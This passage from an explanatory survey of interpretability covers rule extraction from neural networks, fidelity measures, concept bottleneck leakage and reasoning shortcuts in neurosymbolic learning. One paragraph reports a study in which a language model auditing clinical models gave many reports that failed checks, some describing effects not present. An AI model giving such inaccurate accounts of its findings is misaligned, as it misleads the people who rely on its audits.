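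The researchers reduce the number of rules by merging blocks whose truth tables are nearly the same or nearly opposite. The resulting rules are easier to read but no longer match the trained network exactly. On the Adult data, which concern whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, simplification and merging reduced the total size of the rules from 909 to 673 and accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%.

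Small rule sets let people make useful changes. In one example from the Adult data, the researchers edited some of the extracted rules and added one of their own, which raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. They also noticed a rule about country of birth that would probably fail outside the United States.

Readable rules for the Adult data can be learned without starting from a neural network. A generalized linear model that learns its rules directly reached 85.2% accuracy with 16 rules, while the larger truth-table model reached 85.1% with 288. However, the generalized linear model failed to converge on the genetic data, and it can't handle tasks with more than two classes.

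## Learning rules from the network's answers

Pedagogical extraction needs only the network's answers, whereas decompositional extraction needs its weights, and most versions suit only certain kinds of network. In pedagogical extraction, a program sends inputs to the network, records the answers, and learns rules from these pairs as if they were labelled data. This method can therefore work on any classifier, even one that a company offers only as an online service. However, like ECLAIRE's final rules, the rules it produces leave out the hidden units.

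### TREPAN

Programs that learn decision trees run short of examples as the tree grows. If 300 patients start at the top and every test divides them evenly, only about 19 remain after four tests, too few to choose a fifth reliably. A trained network removes this limit because it can label as many new inputs as the program needs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995, uses the network as an oracle, a source of answers to any query. It works as follows:

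1. Run every training example through the network and use the network's answers as labels.
2. Choose which node of the tree to expand. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If half of all inputs reach a node and the disagreement there is 10%, the score is 0.05. A node with a tenth of the inputs and 40% disagreement scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands the busier node first.
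3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the node, generate the rest. Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, explain that the program makes up exactly the shortfall, so 19 patients would lead to 981 queries. TREPAN draws each value at random from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node.
4. Find the single test with the highest gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer divided by the uncertainty about the test's own result.
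5. Try to improve the test by turning it into an M-of-N rule. Each change adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one.
6. Turn a new branch into a leaf if there is less than a 5% chance that its most common answer covers under 95% of the inputs there. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

Suppose a network sounds the alarm when at least two of hot, vibrating and low oil pressure are true, and each condition holds for half the queries, independently of the others. Testing "hot" alone gives a gain ratio of 0.19. Adding "vibrating" and requiring both raises it to 0.38. Adding "low oil pressure" and requiring any two of the three raises it to 1, so the tree needs no more tests.

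Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. The data covered 303 heart patients, 468 possible promoters, 20,000 stretches of DNA that might code for proteins, and 435 voting records from the US Congress. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the original labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, TREPAN | Tests, C4.5 |
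|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, but an M-of-N test can list several conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, TREPAN's trees were much smaller on protein coding (36 against 155), about the same size on voting, and larger on heart disease and promoters. Craven and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by size and didn't test it on readers.

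### Soft trees with learned filters

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree on a network's predicted probabilities as well as the correct labels. For a badly written 3, a network might give a probability of 0.7 to "3" and 0.25 to "8", and these probabilities contain more information for training the tree than the label "3" alone.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree with eight tests on each path reached 94.45% when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network's answers. The gains were similar on two other tasks. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60% on predicting the outcome of Connect 4 games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on recognising printed letters, where the teacher was a group of networks that was 95.9% accurate.

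Each test in the MNIST tree is a filter, a sigmoid unit with a weight for each of the image's 784 pixels. The explanation of an answer is the eight filters along the most probable path. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve all 255 filters, so Frosst and Hinton use only the most probable leaf.

A person can view a filter as a picture and sometimes see what it does. Near the bottom of a smaller MNIST tree, one filter separates 3s from 8s based on the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter for Connect 4 separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. A person can follow the order of a tree's decisions but can't always understand each decision. Working through one path of the larger MNIST tree by hand takes 6,272 multiplications, and a filter may not be describable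 in words.

### Evolved rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce ordinary if-then rules. It starts with 100 rule sets and runs 200 generations of selection, recombination and random changes. Selection favours rule sets that agree with the network and, in some runs, those with fewer conditions. When several rules apply, the method adds up their coefficients for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

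The researchers used three medical data sets. They trained each network on patients whose measurements were all near the middle of the range, then tested the network and the rules on both typical and unusual patients. These are the accuracies when the middle 80% of the data counted as typical:

| Data | Patients | Network | Rules | Rules, random queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | typical | 100.0% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
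| Breast cancer | unusual | 75.9% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| Heart disease | typical | 88.8% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Heart disease | unusual | 77.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| Diabetes | typical | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Diabetes | unusual | 69.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The last column is for rules evolved without the original data, using the network's answers to random inputs within each measurement's range. These rules were usually less accurate, which Kodavanti and colleagues attribute to the network's mistakes in regions with little training data.

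Rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions on the same 80% split from 38.6 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132.4 to 7.0 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes, with little change in accuracy. But the network may not have been necessary, because short rule sets evolved directly from the correct labels came within 1.5 percentage points of NeuroRule's accuracy in all 18 comparisons and were slightly more accurate in 10.

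Kodavanti and colleagues don't report fidelity or the number of rules, but their accuracy figures limit what the fidelity could be. For typical breast-cancer patients, the network made no errors, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy, 94.7%. For unusual patients, the rules were 15 percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of cases, which makes the rules a poor guide to how the network classifies these patients.

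### Language models as rule writers

Language models can also choose the queries and write the description. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra access to the predictions of 32 models of stroke outcomes. For each model, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that combined weighted inputs, changes in slope at chosen thresholds, and products of pairs of inputs. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formulas. Neural networks were the hardest to describe, at 94.1%.

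The formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read one at a glance. GPT-6 Astra also looked for faults in the models, including 24 in which the researchers had planted a flaw, such as a reversed risk factor. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, while a script written for the purpose found all 24. However, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's 1,089 checkable reports of problems failed a check against the audited model. Most of the failed reports described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

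*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixes pedagogical and decompositional extraction. It fits rules to the answers of a language model trained to classify text, but takes the conditions from the model's internal activations. It names each condition after a word, but a condition such as "worse" can be true of a text that doesn't contain that word. Across six two-class tasks, one condition gave an average fidelity of 76.7% and 16 gave 88.8%.

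Other systems use a language model to generate rules or code in smaller pieces. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that asking for a whole tree is often unstable, so its method collects single rules and uses statistics to arrange them into a tree. The tree captures the language model's general knowledge of a subject, not the behaviour of a particular classifier. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes short Python functions that imitate attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which words influence each other. The model then revises each function using examples of its best and worst matches. Producing 1,664 functions cost about $150.

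### Training a network for a small tree to imitate

A small tree may be unable to imitate a network because the network's behaviour is too complicated. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, therefore change how the network is trained. They fit a tree to its current answers and penalise the network if the tree is deep:

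loss = error on the labels + λ × average path length

The average path length is the mean number of tests applied to an input. The original alarm tree applies one test to a cool machine and two to a hot one. If 70% of machines are cool, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

Fitting a tree has no useful derivative, so Wu and colleagues train a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and gradient descent uses the derivative of that prediction. On a speech task, retraining the second network raised the time for one pass through the data from 2,117 to 3,977 seconds, but it is needed only once every 25 passes, so the average is 2,191 seconds. Lost accuracy can be a bigger problem, since a very strong penalty shrinks the tree to almost nothing and makes the network's answers no better than guessing.

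With moderate penalties, the networks were more accurate than ordinary trees of similar depth on tasks from intensive care, HIV treatment and speech. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93%. Wu and colleagues don't want it to reach 100%, because they hope the network will do better than the tree on difficult cases, which are also the ones where a reader would most want an explanation.

A sepsis specialist thought the tree that predicted the need for mechanical ventilation made sense. The tree for deaths in hospital was odd because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. Wu and colleagues treat this as a clue about the network's training. But the tree's fidelity to the network was lowest on this task, at 81%, so the odd predictions may come from the tree rather than the network.

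### What high fidelity can hide

Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals. When they want a readable classifier, the network is only a tool for training it, and they should judge the rules by accuracy. When they want to understand a network that will stay in use, they should judge the rules by fidelity, and rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign. In both cases, the rules should also be comprehensible and give consistent answers when the whole process is repeated.

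Even for the second goal, a high overall fidelity isn't enough. Suppose 80 of 1,000 machines are about to overheat:

| Machines | Number | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 920 | silent | silent |
| Overheating, caught by the network | 30 | alarm | alarm |
| Overheating, missed by the network | 50 | silent | alarm |

The rules agree with the network on 950 machines, so fidelity is 95%, but they disagree with it on all 50 of its errors. An engineer who took the rules as a description of the network would believe the network catches every overheating machine, when it misses five out of eight.

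TREPAN's stopping rule can also cause the opposite mistake. If the network raises an alarm for 3% of the machines in a branch, TREPAN can turn that branch into a leaf labelled "silent". The leaf is 97% faithful to the network but misses every alarm in that branch.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

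In the table, the network raises an alarm for 3% of machines and the rules for 8%. They would agree on 89.5% of machines by chance (0.03 × 0.08 + 0.97 × 0.92), so kappa is only 0.52. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8 before it counts a rule as faithful. It also requires the rule's accuracy to be within three percentage points of the model's, but the rules in the table are five points more accurate.

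A more direct check is to measure fidelity separately on the network's errors. Craven and Shavlik didn't do this, but their figures allow an estimate. When there are only two classes and the tree and the network disagree, one of them must be right. On promoters, they disagreed on 14.3% of examples and the network was 3 points more accurate, so the tree must have been right, and the network wrong, on about 5.7% of examples. The network got 9.4% wrong in total, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding and 83% for voting. MofN's rules did worse, reproducing 10% of the promoter network's errors on its training examples.

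Gao and colleagues report that their rules matched the classifiers on 66.2% of the examples that the classifiers got wrong. When they refitted the rules to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' answers, average fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%. Overall fidelity was therefore almost useless for telling whether the rules described the classifier or just the task.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

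Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that always agreed with a network would make the network unnecessary, since people could use the explanation instead. If the two agree only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't identify the wrong ones should trust neither the explanations nor the network. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that has more than 130 inputs and is used in US courts.

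The claim that a perfect explanation could replace the network holds only if the explanation is also readable. A tree that reproduces a ReLU network exactly may have a billion branches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method called born-again trees, which finds the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer as a collection of trees. If that tree is small, it can replace the collection, as Rudin says, but a huge tree doesn't help a reader much, even with perfect fidelity. Some people, such as a regulator examining a company's product, also need to understand a model they can't replace.

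An engineer can partly address Rudin's worry about the remaining 10% by running both the rules and the network on each case and discarding the explanation if they disagree. But the two may also reach the same answer for different reasons. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores. The simpler model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

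The same thing could happen with the alarm. If every hot machine in a factory also had low oil pressure, the rule "low oil pressure and vibrating" could match a network that used only temperature and vibration. The rule would stop matching the network once someone topped up the oil on a hot, vibrating machine. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of using open language models to explain closed ones, also found that models can agree in their predictions even when they differ in which inputs mattered.

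*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that science often relies on simplified models, and that approximate explanations can be useful if people know where those explanations fail. It adds that readable models also only approximate the world. That is true, but an extracted rule can also misdescribe the network, which is not a risk when the rule itself makes the decision. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) more modestly asks for rules that match every answer observed so far, without claiming that they show how the network reached those answers.

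*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers have often called a model interpretable by design and later found its explanations unfaithful. This objection is strong against networks that highlight the words they supposedly relied on. It is weaker against a short list of hard rules, because the list is the whole calculation, although its labels can still be wrong.

### Choosing the inputs and repeating the extraction

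A fidelity score also depends on which inputs it is measured on. TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, which loses the correlations between features. Suppose 10% of machines are hot, 10% vibrate, and they are always the same machines. Independent draws would produce a hot, vibrating machine in only 1% of queries instead of 10%, and 18% of queries would describe machines with just one of the two problems. The tree might then use several tests to classify machines that never occur. However, if a broken fan could one day make a machine hot without making it vibrate, queries about hot machines that don't vibrate would be useful.

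The right inputs are even harder to choose for programs that act repeatedly, because each action affects the situations that follow. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, notes that fidelity can differ between the situations the network meets, those the rules meet when they are in control, and those chosen because they matter. In one example, large trees matched a car-driving program on more than 99.9% of test cases but were only about half as good at avoiding crashes as medium-sized trees. This is consistent with results from other control tasks, where distilled trees lost reward.

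Repeating an extraction can also produce different rules. If "temperature above 80" and "oil pressure below 2" are almost equally good first tests, a few random queries can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the tree may change with it. Tree regularization reduced this problem in an artificial task. With a strong penalty, 7 of 10 runs gave trees with the same structure and the other three gave similar trees, while with a weak penalty the trees varied greatly in size and shape.

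Someone with an interest in the result can exploit this freedom. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) discusses research by Aïvodji and colleagues, who built trees that imitated a black box but looked fairer than the black box, with some loss of fidelity. An outsider could expose the deception with a single case where the tree and the black box gave different answers, but would have to find one.

### Searching for disagreements with a solver

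Random queries can miss a disagreement between the rules and the network. If the two differ on 0.1% of inputs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random queries will all show agreement. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, can look for a disagreement directly. An engineer gives it the network's arithmetic, the rules, and the requirement that their answers differ. The solver either returns an input on which they differ or proves that none exists.

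The alarm with two ReLU units adds the number of degrees above 80 °C to four times the number of mm/s of vibration above 5, and sounds when the total is more than 6. Someone might describe it with the rule "temperature above 86 or vibration above 6.5". To find an alarm this rule misses, the solver searches for a temperature of at most 86 and a vibration of at most 6.5 with a total above 6. It could return 84 °C and 6 mm/s, where the total is 8. A search for false alarms would find nothing, because either condition alone pushes the total above 6, so the rule's only errors are missed alarms. The engineer can add the missed case to the training examples, learn new rules and search again.

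The idea is older than TREPAN. Craven and Shavlik mention a method by Thrun (1995) that could verify an M-of-N rule against a network but could not find short sets of rules on its own. Verification can take a lot of computing time. Checking whether "hot and vibrating" always leads to an alarm means checking whether those two facts are a sufficient reason, which is coNP-complete for multilayer networks with true-or-false inputs. The solver may also return an impossible case, such as a machine at −300 °C, unless the engineer rules out such readings.

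## Keeping the rules symbolic and learning only their inputs

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns raw data, such as a photograph, into a few named concepts, and explicit rules turn those concepts into an answer. Training can change the network but not the rules, so there is no need to try to recover them from the network afterward by rule extraction.

Suppose the factory replaces the alarm's sensors with a thermal camera and a microphone. A threshold test on a single pixel wouldn't be useful, so one network uses the image to estimate the probability that the machine is hot, and another uses the sound to estimate the probability that it is vibrating. The engineer's rule, "if hot and vibrating, sound the alarm", then combines the two estimates. Gradient descent adjusts only the networks, so the rule can't change from requiring both conditions to requiring two of three, as it did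 in the fine-tuned alarm.

### How gradients pass through fixed rules

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply the probabilities of facts. The program finds the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of every combination of facts that leads to it.

Their main test was adding two handwritten digits. The programmer writes the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits, and a network learns to recognise the digits. The training examples are pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Suppose a pair has the label 5, and the network currently gives these probabilities:

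- first image: 0.5 for "3" and 0.5 for "8"
- second image: 0.9 for "2" and 0.1 for "7"

Only 3 and 2 add up to 5, so the probability of the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Its derivative is 0.9 with respect to the probability that the first image is a 3, and 0 with respect to the probability that it is an 8. Backpropagation carries these derivatives to the network's weights, and the resulting update makes "3" more likely for the first image, so the rule lets a label for the sum train the network on each digit.

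The signal can be weak for some inputs. In another example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player wins if a ball is red or if at least one of two coins shows heads. The network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and the probability of winning is 0.96. The derivative of the winning probability is 0.4 for the first coin but only 0.05 for the second, because the second coin matters only if the first shows tails and the ball isn't red.

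DeepProbLog multiplies probabilities, like the product version of "and", but counts each fact only once. It therefore gives "hot and hot and vibrating" the same score as "hot and vibrating", whereas the product version gives the first a lower score. This can take a lot of computing time, because adding up all the combinations of facts is #P-complete in general. DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is often much smaller than the full list of combinations.

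On digit addition, DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary image network that had to learn addition as well. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the rules, although somewhat less accurately because errors in recognising digits accumulate.

DeepProbLog can also learn missing steps in a program. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program but left out the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, the completed program sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, compared with 20.65% for an earlier system. The programmer can still read the sorting procedure, but the decision to swap is now inside a network.

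### Learning rules over named concepts

Concept bottleneck models have the same two stages but usually learn both. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts named by experts, such as "bone spurs", and then use only those predictions to estimate, for example, the severity of arthritis. These networks were about as accurate on the final task as ordinary networks. The training data must include concept labels, which are often expensive to collect.

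The second stage is often a weighted sum or another network, but it can also produce rules, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out. Logic Explained Networks, a method by Ciravegna and colleagues, trains a network on the concepts while encouraging it to use only a few. The method then records which of those few concepts are true for each training example and joins the results with "or". If the alarm's network had the concepts hot, vibrating, humid and noisy but relied only on the first two, the method would give "hot and vibrating". This is also rule extraction, but the inputs are named concepts instead of pixels.

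A person can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. If the camera network labels a cool machine "hot" because sunlight is falling on it, a mechanic can set "hot" to 0 and the alarm will stop. This works only if the concept scores carry no information beyond the concepts themselves.

### Leakage through concept scores

The fine-tuned alarm leaked because near misses affected its answer. Concept scores can leak in the same way. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. But the first stage could give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail, and dogs the reverse. The second stage could then separate cats from dogs by checking which score is higher.

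Correcting a concept by hand can make such a model's answer wrong. Setting "fur" to 1 for a dog makes the concept more accurate, but fur now scores higher than tail, so the answer changes to "cat".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even if the concepts have nothing to do with the task. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Its accuracy was 69%, rather than the expected 50%.

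The first network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so it could not have learned to encode them. Its scores reflect how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about which digit the image shows. Someone who looked only at the second network might conclude that being a 4 or a 5 helps to predict the answer, even though the data set contains no 4s or 5s.

Their other main experiment used the same two-of-three rule as the fine-tuned alarm. Each example had three independent hidden values, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The researchers gave the model concept labels for only two of the three values. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example.

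A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. This is the theoretical maximum, because in half of all cases exactly one of the two is positive, and the answer then depends entirely on the third value. When both stages were trained jointly and the network used soft scores for the concepts, the AUC was 0.999. The two scores must therefore have contained information about the third value, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

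Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently learn the third value and sometimes contained information about the other two. A method that removes correlations between concepts also failed, because two scores can be uncorrelated and still contain information about each other.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) examined which parts of the input the concept scores depended on and found that those parts matched nothing meaningful. This is a failure of grounding as well as leakage, because a score for "wing colour" should depend on the wing.

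### What hard concepts cost

Rounding the concepts to true or false removes the information in near misses. In the two-of-three experiment, rounding lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.875. Most of that drop comes from the missing concept, because a hard rule given the true values of all three would be right every time.

Havasi and colleagues identify a second reason hard concepts do worse. Most models predict each concept separately, so they can't represent that an animal has fur or scales but never both. The researchers let each prediction depend on the ones before it, and they added a side channel of extra true-or-false concepts that the model learns without labels. With these changes, hard models became competitive with soft ones and predicted concepts more accurately.

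They also propose a score for how complete a set of concepts is:

completeness = I(answer; concepts) / I(answer; concepts and input)

I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount that knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. For the two-of-three rule, both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. Two concepts determine the answer in half of all cases, so they provide half a bit. If the full input always determines the answer, the completeness of those two concepts is 0.5. A low score is a reason to look for another concept before blaming the rounding.

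The side channel's drawback is that nobody knows what its concepts mean. A user can switch it off, at some loss of accuracy, when the named concepts have to explain the whole answer. Hard concepts can have a similar problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

### Measuring leakage

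Accurate concept predictions can still leak, so researchers have developed separate measures of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well predicted and true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to it. If the predicted concepts do better, they leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information instead. This measure followed the expected trends in artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the mutual information.

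*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two kinds. Task leakage means that a predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the experiment without 4s and 5s, the true concepts contained none, so the whole improvement over guessing was task leakage. Inter-concept leakage means that a predicted concept contains extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, each trained once:

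| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Embeddings leaked about twice as much as single scores, which fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to amplify leakage. The energy-based design looks best because its concepts are free of leakage, but this is only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from those concepts. The concepts therefore explain nothing about how the model reached the answer.

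### Reasoning shortcuts

Concepts can be perfectly hard, with no leakage at all, and still have the wrong meanings. Suppose two valves should always be in the same position, and an alarm should sound if exactly one is open. This is an exclusive-or. A network classifies a photograph of each valve as open or closed, and the training labels say only whether the alarm should sound. Here is what happens if the network swaps "open" and "closed":

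| True positions | Alarm needed? | Network's concepts | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed, closed | no | open, open | no |
| closed, open | yes | open, closed | yes |
| open, closed | yes | closed, open | yes |
| open, open | no | closed, closed | no |

Every answer is right even though the network has learned every concept wrong. More examples won't help, because the table already covers all the possible cases. The mistake appears only when someone reuses the network with another rule, such as "if valve A is open, start the pump".

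Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The car that confused pedestrians with red lights is another example. They count the shortcuts a task allows. If one network looks at both valves together, it can map each of the two "no" cases to either "no" case, and each of the two "yes" cases to either "yes" case. That gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network classifies each valve separately, the only shortcut left is the swap in the table.

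Relaxing the rules doesn't remove the problem, because softened rules usually keep the same best solutions as the hard rules, including the unintended ones (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023).

Whether shortcuts exist depends on four things:

- **The rules.** If the label were the number of open valves instead of "exactly one", swapping the positions would turn 0 into 2, and training would correct it.
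- **The training cases.** Suppose the only sums in the digit task are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
- **The network's structure.** A network that processes each input separately has fewer ways to mix them up.
- **The loss.** Training can reward more than correct answers, for example by requiring that the concepts contain enough information to redraw the image.

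The camera-and-microphone alarm is safer than the valve example. If "hot" depends only on the camera and "vibrating" only on the microphone, and the training data include machines with just one of the two problems, the correct reading is the only one that always gives the right alarm. But if all the vibrating machines in the data are also hot, the camera network can output "hot" for every machine without causing an error. The alarm then depends only on the microphone network, and the first machine that vibrates without being hot will set off a false alarm.

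Under some conditions, correct answers do guarantee correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem for systems like DeepProbLog. If the input determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and there are no shortcuts, then any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut that occurs when rules serve mainly as constraints during training. A network can satisfy "if hot, then dangerous" by never classifying anything as hot, without having to learn what "dangerous" means.

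### How often shortcuts occur

A task that allows shortcuts doesn't force a network to learn one. To see how often it happens, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) trained networks until 30 of each kind gave nearly perfect answers, then checked their concepts. The training data included every combination of concepts. The tests covered DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a penalty for breaking the rules) and Logic Tensor Networks (which use fuzzy logic). The table gives the share of networks that had learned a shortcut:

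| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, inputs processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original DeepProbLog experiment also classified each digit separately, which is the safe arrangement. The zero for exclusive-or depends on having three bits. If one network classifies all three and swaps 0 and 1, the swap reverses the answer, so training rules it out. With two bits, as with the valves, the swap would leave the answer unchanged, so training would not rule it out.

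Separate processing wasn't enough when the training data lacked some combinations. In another digit task, the data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The networks scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a system's positive answers are right with how many of the true positives it finds. No single remedy worked for any of the three systems. Combining concept labels, redrawing the image and a penalty for using too few concepts raised the digit scores to 96% for DeepProbLog and 99% for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47% for the semantic loss.

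The same paper tested DeepProbLog on photographs from real driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions:

| Training | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With the penalty for using too few concepts | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Concept labels raised the score on concepts by 21 percentage points and lowered the score on actions by about three. An engineer who compared only the action scores would choose the model that did worse on concepts.

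### Removing shortcuts or exposing them

Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts, but in the worst case someone has to label every combination of concepts. Prototypes need fewer labels because they tie each concept to a handful of labelled examples. They can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same concept form clear clusters. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither method removed every shortcut in the driving task.

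A second task can also help. Training networks to predict both the sum and the product of two digits raised their scores on the digits themselves to at least 98%, from almost zero with sums alone. Training on products alone wasn't enough. In the valve example, an engineer could add labels for whether water is flowing, since water flows only if both valves are open.

Designers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a logic solver to search for any wrong assignment of meanings that satisfies all the constraints. If the solver finds one, the method adds constraints until none remains. The paper also gives a case where ruling out confusion between pairs of concepts isn't enough, because three or more concepts can still exchange meanings in a cycle. "Hot" could mean vibrating, "vibrating" could mean noisy,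 and "noisy" could mean hot.

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least show its uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks to reach different solutions. If half of the networks swap "open" and "closed", their average for each valve is 0.5, so the mechanic knows not to rely on either concept.

However, the alarm must not treat these averages as independent. When exactly one valve is open, every network in the group predicts this, and the alarm should sound. Two independent probabilities of 0.5 would give only a 50% chance that exactly one valve is open. The method therefore has to track which concepts occur together.

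Learning the rules as well as the concepts creates more shortcuts. If a network reverses the meaning of "open" for only one valve, a learned rule can compensate by sounding the alarm when the two concepts match. The system then gives the right answers using the wrong concepts and the wrong rule. Marconato and colleagues report that labels can correct the concepts in such systems but may not recover the right rule. With a fixed rule, an engineer at least knows that any mistake must be in the concepts.

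### Writing rules over image filters

NeSyFOLD, a method by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, starts with a trained image network and finds the concepts afterwards. Each filter in the network's last layer responds to some visual pattern. NeSyFOLD turns each filter's response into true or false, and a program learns rules from these values. For the thermal camera, a rule might be "if filter 54 is on and filter 12 is off, sound the alarm".

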